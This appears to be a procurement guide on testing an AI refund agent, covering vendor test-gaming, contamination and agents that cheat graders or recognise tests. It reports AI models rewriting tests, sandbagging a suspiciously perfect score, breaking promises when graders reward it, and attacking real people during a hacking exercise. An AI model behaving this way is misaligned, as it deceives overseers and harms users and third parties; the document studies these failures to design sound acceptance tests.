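| Assessment | What it examines | Who chooses the assessor | What the refund agency can learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST's AI Technology Evaluation | How well AI models do tasks on unreleased data | Nobody; NIST runs the tests | How models compare on a particular task |
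| FedRAMP | The security of a cloud service | Usually the cloud company | Whether the hosted service protects the agency's records |
| ISO 42001 | How an organization manages its AI | The organization | Whether the vendor has sound procedures |
| AIUC-1 | Safeguards for a particular AI agent | The vendor chooses the auditor, but AIUC runs the technical tests | Whether the agent resists attacks such as hidden instructions |

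None of these would tell the agency whether the agent applies its refund rules correctly.

The NIST program comes closest to an independent version of the agency's own suite. NIST launched it in July as a neutral host for tests on data that developers haven't seen (NIST, 2026). A "data provider" submits an original dataset and a task, and "model providers" volunteer their models for testing. The data provider doesn't have to build the infrastructure or run the tests, which would appeal to a small agency.

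NIST's testbed program began with three tests and results from one model, and it will accept very few additional tests and models in its first phase. Bennet (2026) reported in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* that the initial tasks all involve analyzing images and cover quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST eventually wants the program to include hundreds of tasks and handle sensitive but unclassified government data.

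Even if NIST accepted a set of refund requests, the current program wouldn't provide an acceptance test. It tests models that their owners submit, so a vendor could decline to take part. To serve as one, it would also have to test the whole agent rather than just the underlying model. NIST's *FAQs* says that the results will be public and aren't an endorsement, and that users shouldn't expect similar performance on new data and tasks. An agency could still use the scores to decide which vendors to invite.

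FedRAMP, the US government's security program for cloud services, offers another model. An accredited private assessor, whose competence an outside body has checked, examines a cloud service, and many agencies can then rely on the same assessment. A similar program for AI agents could save buyers a lot of duplicated work, but they would first have to agree on what to test. The program would also need protection against the problem in Gujarat, because under FedRAMP the cloud company usually hires and pays the assessor.

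Accredited bodies already certify companies under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit that first reviews the management system's documents and design, then how well it works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with annual audits in between. Kuehnert and colleagues found that agencies often fall back on ISO certificates or SOC 2 reports on a company's general controls when fact sheets contain too little information. Such certificates can show that a vendor is well run, but its agent may still make errors such as refusing valid refunds.

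AIUC-1 is more specific to agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched it in 2025. In *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), Schellman, the first firm authorized to audit against it, lists tests for made-up answers, hidden instructions, leaks of private data and unsafe use of tools. Those are close to the actions that should fail a refund agent outright. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, the certificate lasts 12 months and requires new technical tests at least every three months. Frequent retesting is useful for a product that changes often.

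The weak point of AIUC-1 certification is how much of the process the vendor and AIUC control. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data the certificate covers. The vendor also picks the auditor. AIUC wrote the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. According to Schellman, AIUC also helps the vendor fix gaps before testing begins. This may well make agents safer, but it also means AIUC is testing fixes it helped to design.

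AIUC's founders argue that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money on a certified agent that caused harm. This argument is reasonable for harms the insurance covers, but weaker for ordinary mistakes, such as wrongly refusing an $85 refund, which may never lead to a claim.

Buyers will probably see more of these certificates, since the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced in June that companies could display the AIUC-1 mark in its registry of cloud providers. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly test. An agency that does both can treat the certificate as evidence about some of the actions it forbids the agent to take, and spend more of its own testing on refund decisions.

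### Authorship, funding and access: the FrontierMath dispute

A score can be open to doubt even when an independent organization wrote the test. In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult math problems. The following month, OpenAI said its o3 model had scored about 25%, when other leading models scored below 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, and that this hadn't become public until the day OpenAI unveiled o3. Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems hadn't known about the funding.

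Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalizing, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models on the benchmark and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or answers with anyone else.

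Epoch gave somewhat different accounts of what it could disclose. In a reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu wrote that the contract had specifically prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the funding and OpenAI's access to the data. In the later statement, Epoch said it needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly but could have told contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and acknowledged that it should have been more open with them.

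None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, but people who saw the 25% score couldn't rule it out. Epoch, rather than OpenAI, had written the benchmark, but that didn't resolve their doubt about who had seen the answers.

Withholding the solutions to 50 problems reduces that doubt, even though the funding is unchanged. It doesn't remove the doubt, because a company that has the problems can hire mathematicians to solve them. Withholding the answers would help even less for the refund agent, because anyone with the requests, the records and the agency's rules could work out most of the correct decisions in an afternoon.

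A test can be good even if the vendor pays for it, provided the tester controls the cases, keeps them private and is free to report a failure. But an agency can write and pay for every case itself and still learn very little if the vendor gets a copy a month before the test. The contract should specify separately who writes the cases, who pays for them, who owns them, who can see the requests and the answers before the test, and who may disclose the results. OpenAI and Epoch had agreed on most of these points, but outsiders didn't know the terms when they first saw o3's score.

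## How vendors fit products to known tests

A vendor that knows what a test contains will prepare for it, and much of that preparation is what the buyer wants. If the test suite for a refund agent includes closed bank accounts, the vendor has a reason to make the agent handle them properly. But the vendor can also use its knowledge of the cases to raise its score in ways that don't help people who are owed refunds.

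### Building to the specification

Vendors have a fair defense against the charge of "teaching to the test". A buyer that publishes a test is telling vendors what it wants, and they are supposed to build to the buyer's specification, just as a bolt maker is supposed to match the specified diameter.

Fitting a product to a known test does the buyer no harm when the test covers everything the buyer is asking for. Suppose an agency charges 40 permit fees and the suite checks that the agent knows each one. A vendor that copies the 40 fees out of the test has done the whole job. The same is true if the agent has to export a file that opens in the agency's accounting program, and the test checks this by opening an exported file there.

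It doesn't hold when the cases are only a sample of the work, as the 200 refund requests are. In the extreme case, a vendor could store the 200 correct answers and have the agent look them up. The agent would get a perfect score without being able to handle a real request, and the earlier calculations of the buyer's risk would be invalid.

A simple question separates preparation from gaming: would the change also help on unseen cases of the same work?

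| What the vendor does | Does it help with unseen requests? | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Makes the agent check that an account is open before paying | Yes | Preparation |
| Corrects a misreading of the refund rules that one case exposed | Yes | Preparation |
| Adds a rule that applies only to the permit number in case 137 | No | Gaming |
| Lets the agent work out each answer three times and compare them | Yes, if it also does so in use, at a cost the agency has agreed to | Preparation, on that condition |
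| Switches to a better model when it sees a test record | No | Gaming |

The agency can answer this question by writing some test cases the vendor has not seen and running the agent on them. It does not need to establish what the vendor intended, which it could rarely prove.

### Test cases in the training data

Contamination can inflate a model's score when test cases or their answers end up in its training data. AI companies train on enormous amounts of public text, so this can happen without anyone planning it, and often without the vendor knowing.

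SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented example. It consists of 500 programming tasks, each based on a problem reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model sees the problem and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its solution. Developers used the benchmark widely from 2024, but in February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

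OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, choosing ones that its o3 model didn't reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most often, the tests required a detail that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name. Other tests checked for fixes that the description left out. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower because OpenAI picked hard tasks, but the roughly 82 flawed tasks are still 16% of the total. If all of them were impossible, a model without inside knowledge couldn't score above about 84%. The best published score had already reached 80.9%.

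GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description didn't mention. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the real project had added this parameter around version 4.1. A model that understood the problem but didn't remember this detail would probably have failed, so the flawed tests gave an advantage to models that had memorized the answers.

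OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task, changing its approach over 15 turns to draw out anything they remembered. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID. These results don't show how much of a typical score came from memory, and OpenAI gave no estimate, but a buyer shouldn't rely on a test when that share is unknown. Epoch AI's page describing the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed".

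Asking a model to recite a test's answers can show that it has seen them. A model that can't recite them may still have seen the test and scored higher because of it. A more general check is to write new cases of the same kind and compare the model's scores on the two sets.

Suppose the refund agent passes 194 of the 200 known cases and 180 of 200 fresh ones. If it were equally good at both, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If it instead passed 45 of only 50 fresh cases, the same gap would occur by chance about 5% of the time, so the evidence of a real difference would be much weaker.

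The fresh cases might also be harder. The agency can check this by running both sets on another vendor's agent that has seen neither. If that agent scores about the same on both, difficulty probably doesn't explain the gap.

New test cases have exposed this kind of problem before. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) cites IFBench, a 2025 test of how well models follow precise instructions. Developers had trained models on a small set of instructions that a program could check, and the models did poorly on the new ones in IFBench.

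To address contamination, the contract can require the vendor to promise that neither it nor its model supplier will train on the cases, and it can let the agency replace any case with a new one of the same type. The right to replace cases is the stronger protection because it works even if someone breaks the promise or never knew about the exposure. If the agency has to circulate the cases, OpenAI recommends password-protecting the files and filtering training data for "canary strings", which are distinctive pieces of text that mark a document as test material.

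### Tuning on the known cases

A vendor can fit an agent to a test without changing the model by adjusting the harness, which is the instructions, tools and control code around the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that changing the harness moved Claude Opus 4.5's score on SWE-Bench Pro by 9.5 percentage points, about twice the gap between the best and worst of six leading models in a single harness.

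Vendors therefore have good reason to tune the harness, and an AI agent can now do it for them. The agent runs the cases, reads the logs of the failures, edits the instructions or tools, and tries again. A vendor that has the acceptance cases can easily run this loop on them.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested whether such improvements carry over to unseen tasks. They split the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, into 45 for tuning, 10 for choosing the best harness and 34 for the final test. Three models averaged 63.2% on the 34 unseen tasks both before and after tuning.

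The researchers describe this as severe overfitting, but their evidence is weaker than that description suggests. When they tuned and tested on the same 89 tasks, the average rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%, so there was little gain to lose. On 34 tasks, a two-point gain is less than one task, so the experiment could easily have missed it.

Wang and colleagues found that a simpler method produced a much larger gain. The agent tried each task five times and kept a solution that passed the tests, which brought the average score to 82.0%. A vendor with a copy of the grader could do the same with the refund suite, but not with real requests.

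Tuning helped a lot on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to work out. An agent using Claude Opus 4.8 raised its average score from 43.3 to 77.5 by revising its own harness as it played each game. The goal was to play that game well, so fitting the harness to it was legitimate, just as it is legitimate to build a product to its specification.

Other studies have found clearer signs of overfitting. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which the gains from tuning shrank markedly or disappeared on new tasks. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, one tuning method, GEPA, did well on the first set of tasks, but its gains carried over poorly when new tasks arrived.

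*Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that even a test on unseen cases can miss some of this fitting. Cases in the same suite usually share a format, and a harness can come to depend on it. In one benchmark of questions about US Treasury documents, a table follows 95% of the statements that give a unit, such as "millions of dollars". A tuned agent might learn to find units by reading the line above a table. This would work on new questions about the same files but fail on documents with a different layout.

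The researchers measured the effect on 21 difficult tasks from a version of SWE-Bench Pro. HarnessEvolve, an existing tuning method, raised the score by 8.57 points. When the researchers reformatted the problem descriptions and reordered the fields in the tools' replies, without changing the tasks, the gain fell to 3.81 points. Their own method uses a second AI agent to search for such changes during tuning, and it steers the harness away from anything that stops working when the format changes. It kept 10.48 points of an 11.43-point gain. HarnessEvolve's loss equals one task out of 21, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The difference was larger on an artificial benchmark with known shortcuts, where their method scored 38% and HarnessEvolve 18% after the researchers removed the shortcuts.

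The refund suite could contain a shortcut of this kind. Suppose the made-up records always list a duplicate payment directly below the original. The vendor's tuning program detects this pattern and instructs the agent to compare each payment with the next one. The agent then passes every duplicate-payment case, including ones it has never seen. In the real system, a customer may have paid for something else in between, and the agent will tell that customer there was no duplicate.

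So "unseen cases of the same work" has to mean cases that look like the ones the agent will handle in use. An agent's reliance on a particular format is harmless if the real payment system always uses that format. The agency can take its test records from real ones and run some cases twice, changing the row order or the date format the second time. If the score drops sharply on the second run, the drop needs an explanation.

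AI companies know about this risk. DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) warns that a model overfitted to one harness may do substantially worse in another, and gives the model's results in several. An agency that plans to connect the agent to its own tools should also ask for results from several harnesses.

The contract can give the vendor practice cases to tune on freely, freeze the system under test on an agreed date, and use different cases for acceptance. It shouldn't ban tuning, because that would also ban most product improvement.

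### Choosing the best of many variants

A vendor usually has several versions of a product to choose from. If it tests them all and reports the best score, that score will be too high even if each test was fair.

In 2025, Chatbot Arena, a public ranking run by LMArena, became the center of a dispute about fitting products to known tests. Visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a rating. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test many variants privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta had 27 private variants on the site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

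To see how much luck affected the ratings, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. The copies got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could explain the 17-point gap, but a company that could hide the lower rating would rank four places higher without having a better model. Two different versions of a larger model got 1,059 and 1,097. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticized.

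LMArena rejected the conclusions. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it estimated the effect of luck at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and said the effect fades as new votes come in. This is a good reply for a ranking that keeps collecting votes, but it doesn't help the refund agency, whose test ends after 200 cases.

The effect is easy to calculate for the refund suite. Suppose a vendor has several variants that are all equally good, with a 93% chance of passing each case. Their scores average 186, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.93 × 0.07), or about 3.6 cases. The expected score of the best variant is roughly

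best ≈ average + c × standard deviation

where c depends on the number of variants and is about 1.2 for 5 variants, 1.5 for 10 and 2.0 for 27. Exact binomial calculations give slightly lower figures:

| Variants tested | Expected best score | Chance that the best reaches 190 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 186.0 | 17% |
| 5 | 190.1 | 60% |
| 10 | 191.3 | 84% |
| 27 | 192.7 | 99% |

With 27 equally mediocre variants, the vendor can almost always show the agency one that passed. If the agency runs that variant on new cases, its expected score is 186 again. Real variants tend to fail on some of the same cases, which makes their scores more alike and the effect smaller. The arithmetic is the same as for repeated attempts at one acceptance test, but here the vendor makes the attempts before the agency sees anything.

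Variants also differ in quality, and picking the better one is ordinary product development. LMArena made this point too, in a statement quoted by The Decoder, writing that if testing helps companies fit their models to what millions of people prefer, "that's a positive thing." This specification argument holds for a buyer whose users want what the site's voters want.

Singh and colleagues found some evidence that training on data similar to a test can raise a model's score without making it much better at other tasks. When they increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while other tasks benefited little. That may be a real improvement for a company building a general chatbot, but it would help very little in an office that needs an agent to process permit fee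 refunds.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommended that LMArena publish every score and limit each company to perhaps three private variants at a time. A purchase contract can use a simpler rule, in which the vendor names one version before the acceptance test and that version runs on cases that none of the variants has tried. The vendor can still test a thousand variants beforehand, because only real differences between them will carry over to the new cases.

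### Submitting a different version

Naming one version in a contract helps only if the vendor delivers that version. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, a model called Maverick ranked second on Chatbot Arena. According to the newsletter article *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, the ranked version was optimized for conversation, and people couldn't download it.

In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena responded that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a model customized to please human voters. It also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) noted that the customized model consistently gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. LMArena rated the downloadable version below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude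 3.5 Sonnet.

Meta had some defense. Its launch announcement, which Willison reproduced, attributed the rating of 1,417 to "an experimental chat version". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that LMArena didn't specifically forbid customized models and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". But the site didn't disclose that the rated model was different from the one readers could download. LMArena later changed its rules.

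In January 2026, Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit," according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

A refund vendor could similarly use different versions of its agent for different parts of the suite without breaking a carelessly written contract. One version might approve refunds readily and score well on valid requests, while a more cautious version resists hidden instructions and scores well on security. If the contract sets a separate pass mark for each part, it should also require a single version to meet all of them.

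The contract should define the tested version by its release manifest and require the vendor to deliver it. If the agency installs the software itself, a digital fingerprint of the files can prove that nothing has changed. The agency can't check a hosted agent this way, but it can run the acceptance test through the same account and connection that it will use for real requests. Repeating about 40 cases in the first week of use should then expose a much weaker substitute.

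### Products that recognize the test

Some vendors have cheated by making the product they delivered behave differently during the test. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars for years.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that Volkswagen had sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that turned on full emissions controls only during official tests. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* states that in normal driving the cars with 2-liter engines emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and those with 3-liter engines up to nine times. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in 2017 and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

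The software could recognize a test because regulators had published the exact procedure. In the main US city-driving test, the car stands on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds for 1,877 seconds, covering 11.04 miles. Publishing the pattern lets any laboratory run the test fairly, but it also lets carmakers program software to detect the test.

Contag, Li and colleagues worked out the details in *How They Did It* from the engine software and its documentation. When the engine started, the software checked whether the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil were within set ranges. If they were, it kept emissions low in case the car was being tested. It then compared the distance the car had traveled with the time elapsed. Later versions stored up to seven pairs of curves, each pair giving the shortest and longest distances that fitted a known test at each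 moment. Once the car's distance fell outside every pair, the software switched to the dirtier settings for road driving. Scientific American also lists the steering wheel's position among the clues.

This method only has to avoid mistaking a test for ordinary driving, and the software was designed to do that. If it mistook a trip to the store for a test, the car just ran cleaner than necessary for a while.

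Simpler methods also work. In the early 1990s, General Motors sold Cadillacs that ran a dirtier fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, because official tests were run with it off. The company paid an $11 million fine. Contag and colleagues also found that the software in a Fiat diesel made the car clean one of its pollution traps less often once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a laboratory test.

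A vendor could program a refund agent to do the same. Test requests might come from customers with invented names, refer to a practice payment server or arrive 200 at a time. When the software sees these signs, it could send the work to an expensive model that checks every answer twice, and use a cheap one the rest of the time. The vendor would pass the test honestly, in a sense, and then save money on every real request. (An AI model may also recognize a test without anyone having programmed it to, which calls for different remedies.)

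Good agents behave differently in different conditions, so the contract can't simply forbid it. An agent might sensibly use a cheaper model to answer "where is my receipt?" than to handle a disputed payment. The same problem arises in US emissions law, since an engine may need to relax its emissions controls to avoid damage. As the clean-transportation research group ICCT (2016) explains, the law requires manufacturers to list every device that alters those controls and to state what each one senses and why it is justified.

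A buyer can borrow this rule by requiring the vendor to list every condition under which the agent changes its model, instructions, tools or effort, what information triggers each change, and the reason for it. Any omission would be a breach that lets the buyer reject the agent even after acceptance. Volkswagen left its software off its list, so disclosure alone won't stop a vendor determined to cheat. But an undisclosed switch is much easier to prove than an intention to deceive, and the engineers who have to write the list may be less willing to leave something out.

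The agency also needs a way to detect a switch that the vendor has hidden. In Europe, investigators began looking into Fiat Chrysler's diesels after road tests showed much higher emissions than the official tests had. The agency can run a similar check by mixing a few test cases in with real requests, sent from accounts that look like any other customer's. It can also require logs that show which model handled each request, how long it took and what it cost. If the average request took 40 seconds during the acceptance test and takes six seconds a month later, the agency should ask the vendor why.

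## Agents that exploit a grader or recognise a test

An honest vendor can still deliver an agent with an inflated score. The agent may satisfy the grader without doing the task. It may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests, but without anyone having programmed it to.

### Passing without doing the task

Suppose the agency owes a customer $85, but the payment system declines the refund. The agent should pass the case to a clerk. Instead it adds a false entry for an $85 refund to the payment records, which it has permission to edit. The grader compares the records from before and after the run, finds the expected refund and passes the run, but the customer gets no money. This differs from a grader fault, because the grader would have given the right result if the agent had not added the entry.

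An agent can learn to exploit graders during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If the grader checks a program only on certain test inputs, a model that writes a program that works only for those inputs gets the same reward as one that solves the problem. If a vendor builds a refund agent on another company's model, the agent may inherit this habit.

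Coding tasks provide the best measurements of how often this happens. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses existing coding tasks with tests altered so that no correct program can pass. In one task, the correct count for a certain input is 2, but the altered test requires 3. The researchers told the agents to put the written instructions ahead of the tests and not to modify the tests. An agent could therefore pass only by breaking its instructions, which the researchers counted as cheating.

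OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks in one set taken from real software projects, and on 54% in a second set, whose tests contradicted each other. It cheated on only 2.9% of the problems in a set of short, self-contained ones. Some agents rewrote the tests, and others wrote programs that treated the test inputs as special cases. More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

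Those models are now more than a year old, but the problem has continued. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by the research group METR. The model used its intermediate submissions to get information about a task's hidden tests, and METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports early results from a benchmark of tasks with tempting shortcuts, on which Claude Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 about 10%.

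Zhong and colleagues also tried several ways to reduce cheating:

| Change | Agent and tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, short problems | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, software projects | 66% | 54% |
| An option to stop and ask for a person | GPT-5, software projects | 54% | 9% |
| An option to stop and ask for a person | o3, software projects | 49% | 12% |
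| One submission instead of up to ten | Average of all models, software projects | 38% | 33% |

The strict instructions told the agent to stop and explain the problem if a test contradicted the task. They nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short problems but reduced it much less on software projects, so a vendor shouldn't assume that a sentence in the agent's instructions will be enough. The option to ask for a person was far more effective for the two OpenAI models, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

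Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero. It also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks, probably because a programmer can learn from tests what the customer wants. A refund agent gets that information from the agency's rules, so hiding the grader should lower its scores little, if at all.

The agency could borrow the idea of an impossible task by adding ten cases in which the customer is entitled to a refund but the test payment system declines every payment. The only correct outcome is a referral to a clerk. If the agent closes any of these cases as paid, the agency should check the agent's other passes closely.

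### Whether a model sides with the grader

*ImpossibleBench* shows what agents do but not why. A model might have learned a few specific tricks or a more general strategy, such as working out what the grader rewards and doing that. The general strategy would be more worrying for a buyer, because there is usually no grader in real use.

It is hard to measure the difference between a model that follows its developer's wishes and one that follows the grader, because they behave identically as long as the two agree. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore created cases where the developer's wishes and the grader conflict.

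Researchers took two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the automated grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code, while OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both styles work equally well, so if each copy tends to use the style its documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader's preference over the leadership's. The researchers put the preferences into training documents because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in its instructions as a test.

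The first test of the method used models deliberately trained to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target in most cases, but it had trouble with the model trained to please users.

The researchers then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When the documents set two of those three against each other, the results changed much less over the run.

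The researchers also tested honesty. An agent had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
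| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, and 13% of the time when it had learned the opposite. A buyer who tested only the first case would have seen the 91% rate. The late version was also more sensitive to these beliefs than the early one in a second test, which involved falsifying a report.

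These figures show that good behavior in a test can depend on what a model has learned about graders, and that more training on graded tasks can increase this dependence. The trend was clear on only two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the others. The figures don't give a cheating rate for any product on sale, because they come from unreleased versions of an older model and the researchers planted the beliefs.

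### Recognizing a test and acting on it

An agent might recognize every test and still behave exactly as it would in real work, in which case its score would be good evidence. So evaluators need to measure both how often agents recognize tests and how much this changes what they do.

Models seem to be recognising tests more often. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines figures that Anthropic has published for its own models. In Anthropic's automated audits, 43% of the records for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored high for awareness of being in a test, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

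A high score in those audits means that signs of awareness inside the model were connected to a choice it made, so the figures cover more than whether the model recognised a test. But as cheema points out, Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much, so a buyer can't use the 43% to correct a test score.

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave several models a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and some safety filters off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it sent malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

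AISI (2026) found that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognized the test. Both explanations could be true, and the attack rates alone aren't enough to distinguish between them.

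A more direct approach is to change only whether the agent is told it is being tested. Peralice did this with a task that contained an obvious shortcut, adding one line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for the previous version, Fable 5.1.

The experiment took a couple of days, and the author calls it very tentative. It covered one artificial task, and telling a model about a test isn't the same as the model noticing one. But Fable 5.2 also exploited a flawed task from an ordinary benchmark, where nobody had deliberately left a way to cheat. This suggests that a low cheating rate on obvious traps may not carry over to work that looks normal.

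The main problem with Mythos 5 was different. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 was the most extreme.

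Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) quotes AISI's finding that repeatedly telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the attack rate. AISI doesn't know whether the model's talk of simulation caused the attacks or only justified what it was already doing. In separate replays by Anthropic, Mythos 5 stopped only 5% of the time after researchers added evidence that its targets were real.

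If a refund agent pays the wrong account during the acceptance test, the vendor may cite a log entry in which the agent assumed the records were fake, and argue that the failure shouldn't count. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model writes that it is in a simulation. A contract can apply this advice by counting every forbidden action as a failure, whatever the agent wrote about the test. Otherwise the vendor could have the worst failures removed from a score that still includes every pass.

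Refunding permit fees is very different from hacking with safety filters off, and it gives an agent fewer opportunities to do harm. Nobody knows how large these effects are in routine office work, so the agency has to check for them in its own test.

### Safeguards in the acceptance clause

The agency should be able to read the full record of a run, including every tool the agent used and every change it made, as well as the score. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's documentation in which a Claude Mythos model got unauthorized access to the correct answers. The model then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." Anyone who saw only the score would have had no reason to doubt it.

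Clerks can often detect false passes by reading only a sample of the records. Suppose the agent passes 190 of the 200 cases, but ten of those passes are false. Clerks who read 60 of the 190 records, chosen at random, have a 98% chance of seeing at least one false pass. If they recognize only half of the false passes they read, the chance of catching at least one is still about 82%.

An AI model can read all 190 records, but it shouldn't replace the clerks. The AI monitors in *ImpossibleBench* caught 86% to 89% of cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on software projects. The agent's written reasoning is also incomplete. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in around 5% of sampled training runs, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Anyone reading the records should therefore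 concentrate on what the agent did.

The search also has to cover all the records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 records that found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. The scan had left out a set of records that contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases of similar severity.

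If the reviewers find a false pass, the contract should count it as a failure and require the parties to repair the grader and regrade the other runs. The vendor should be able to see the record and dispute the finding, since an unusual solution can look like cheating to someone who expected a different one.

Graders, correct answers and other agents' results should sit on a system that the agent under test can't reach. The refund agent should be able to change payment records only through the tools it will have in real use. If those tools let it edit the records, that is another reason for the grader to check the account ledger. Before the test starts, someone also needs to check that these barriers work. In all four incidents that Anthropic reviewed, the model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

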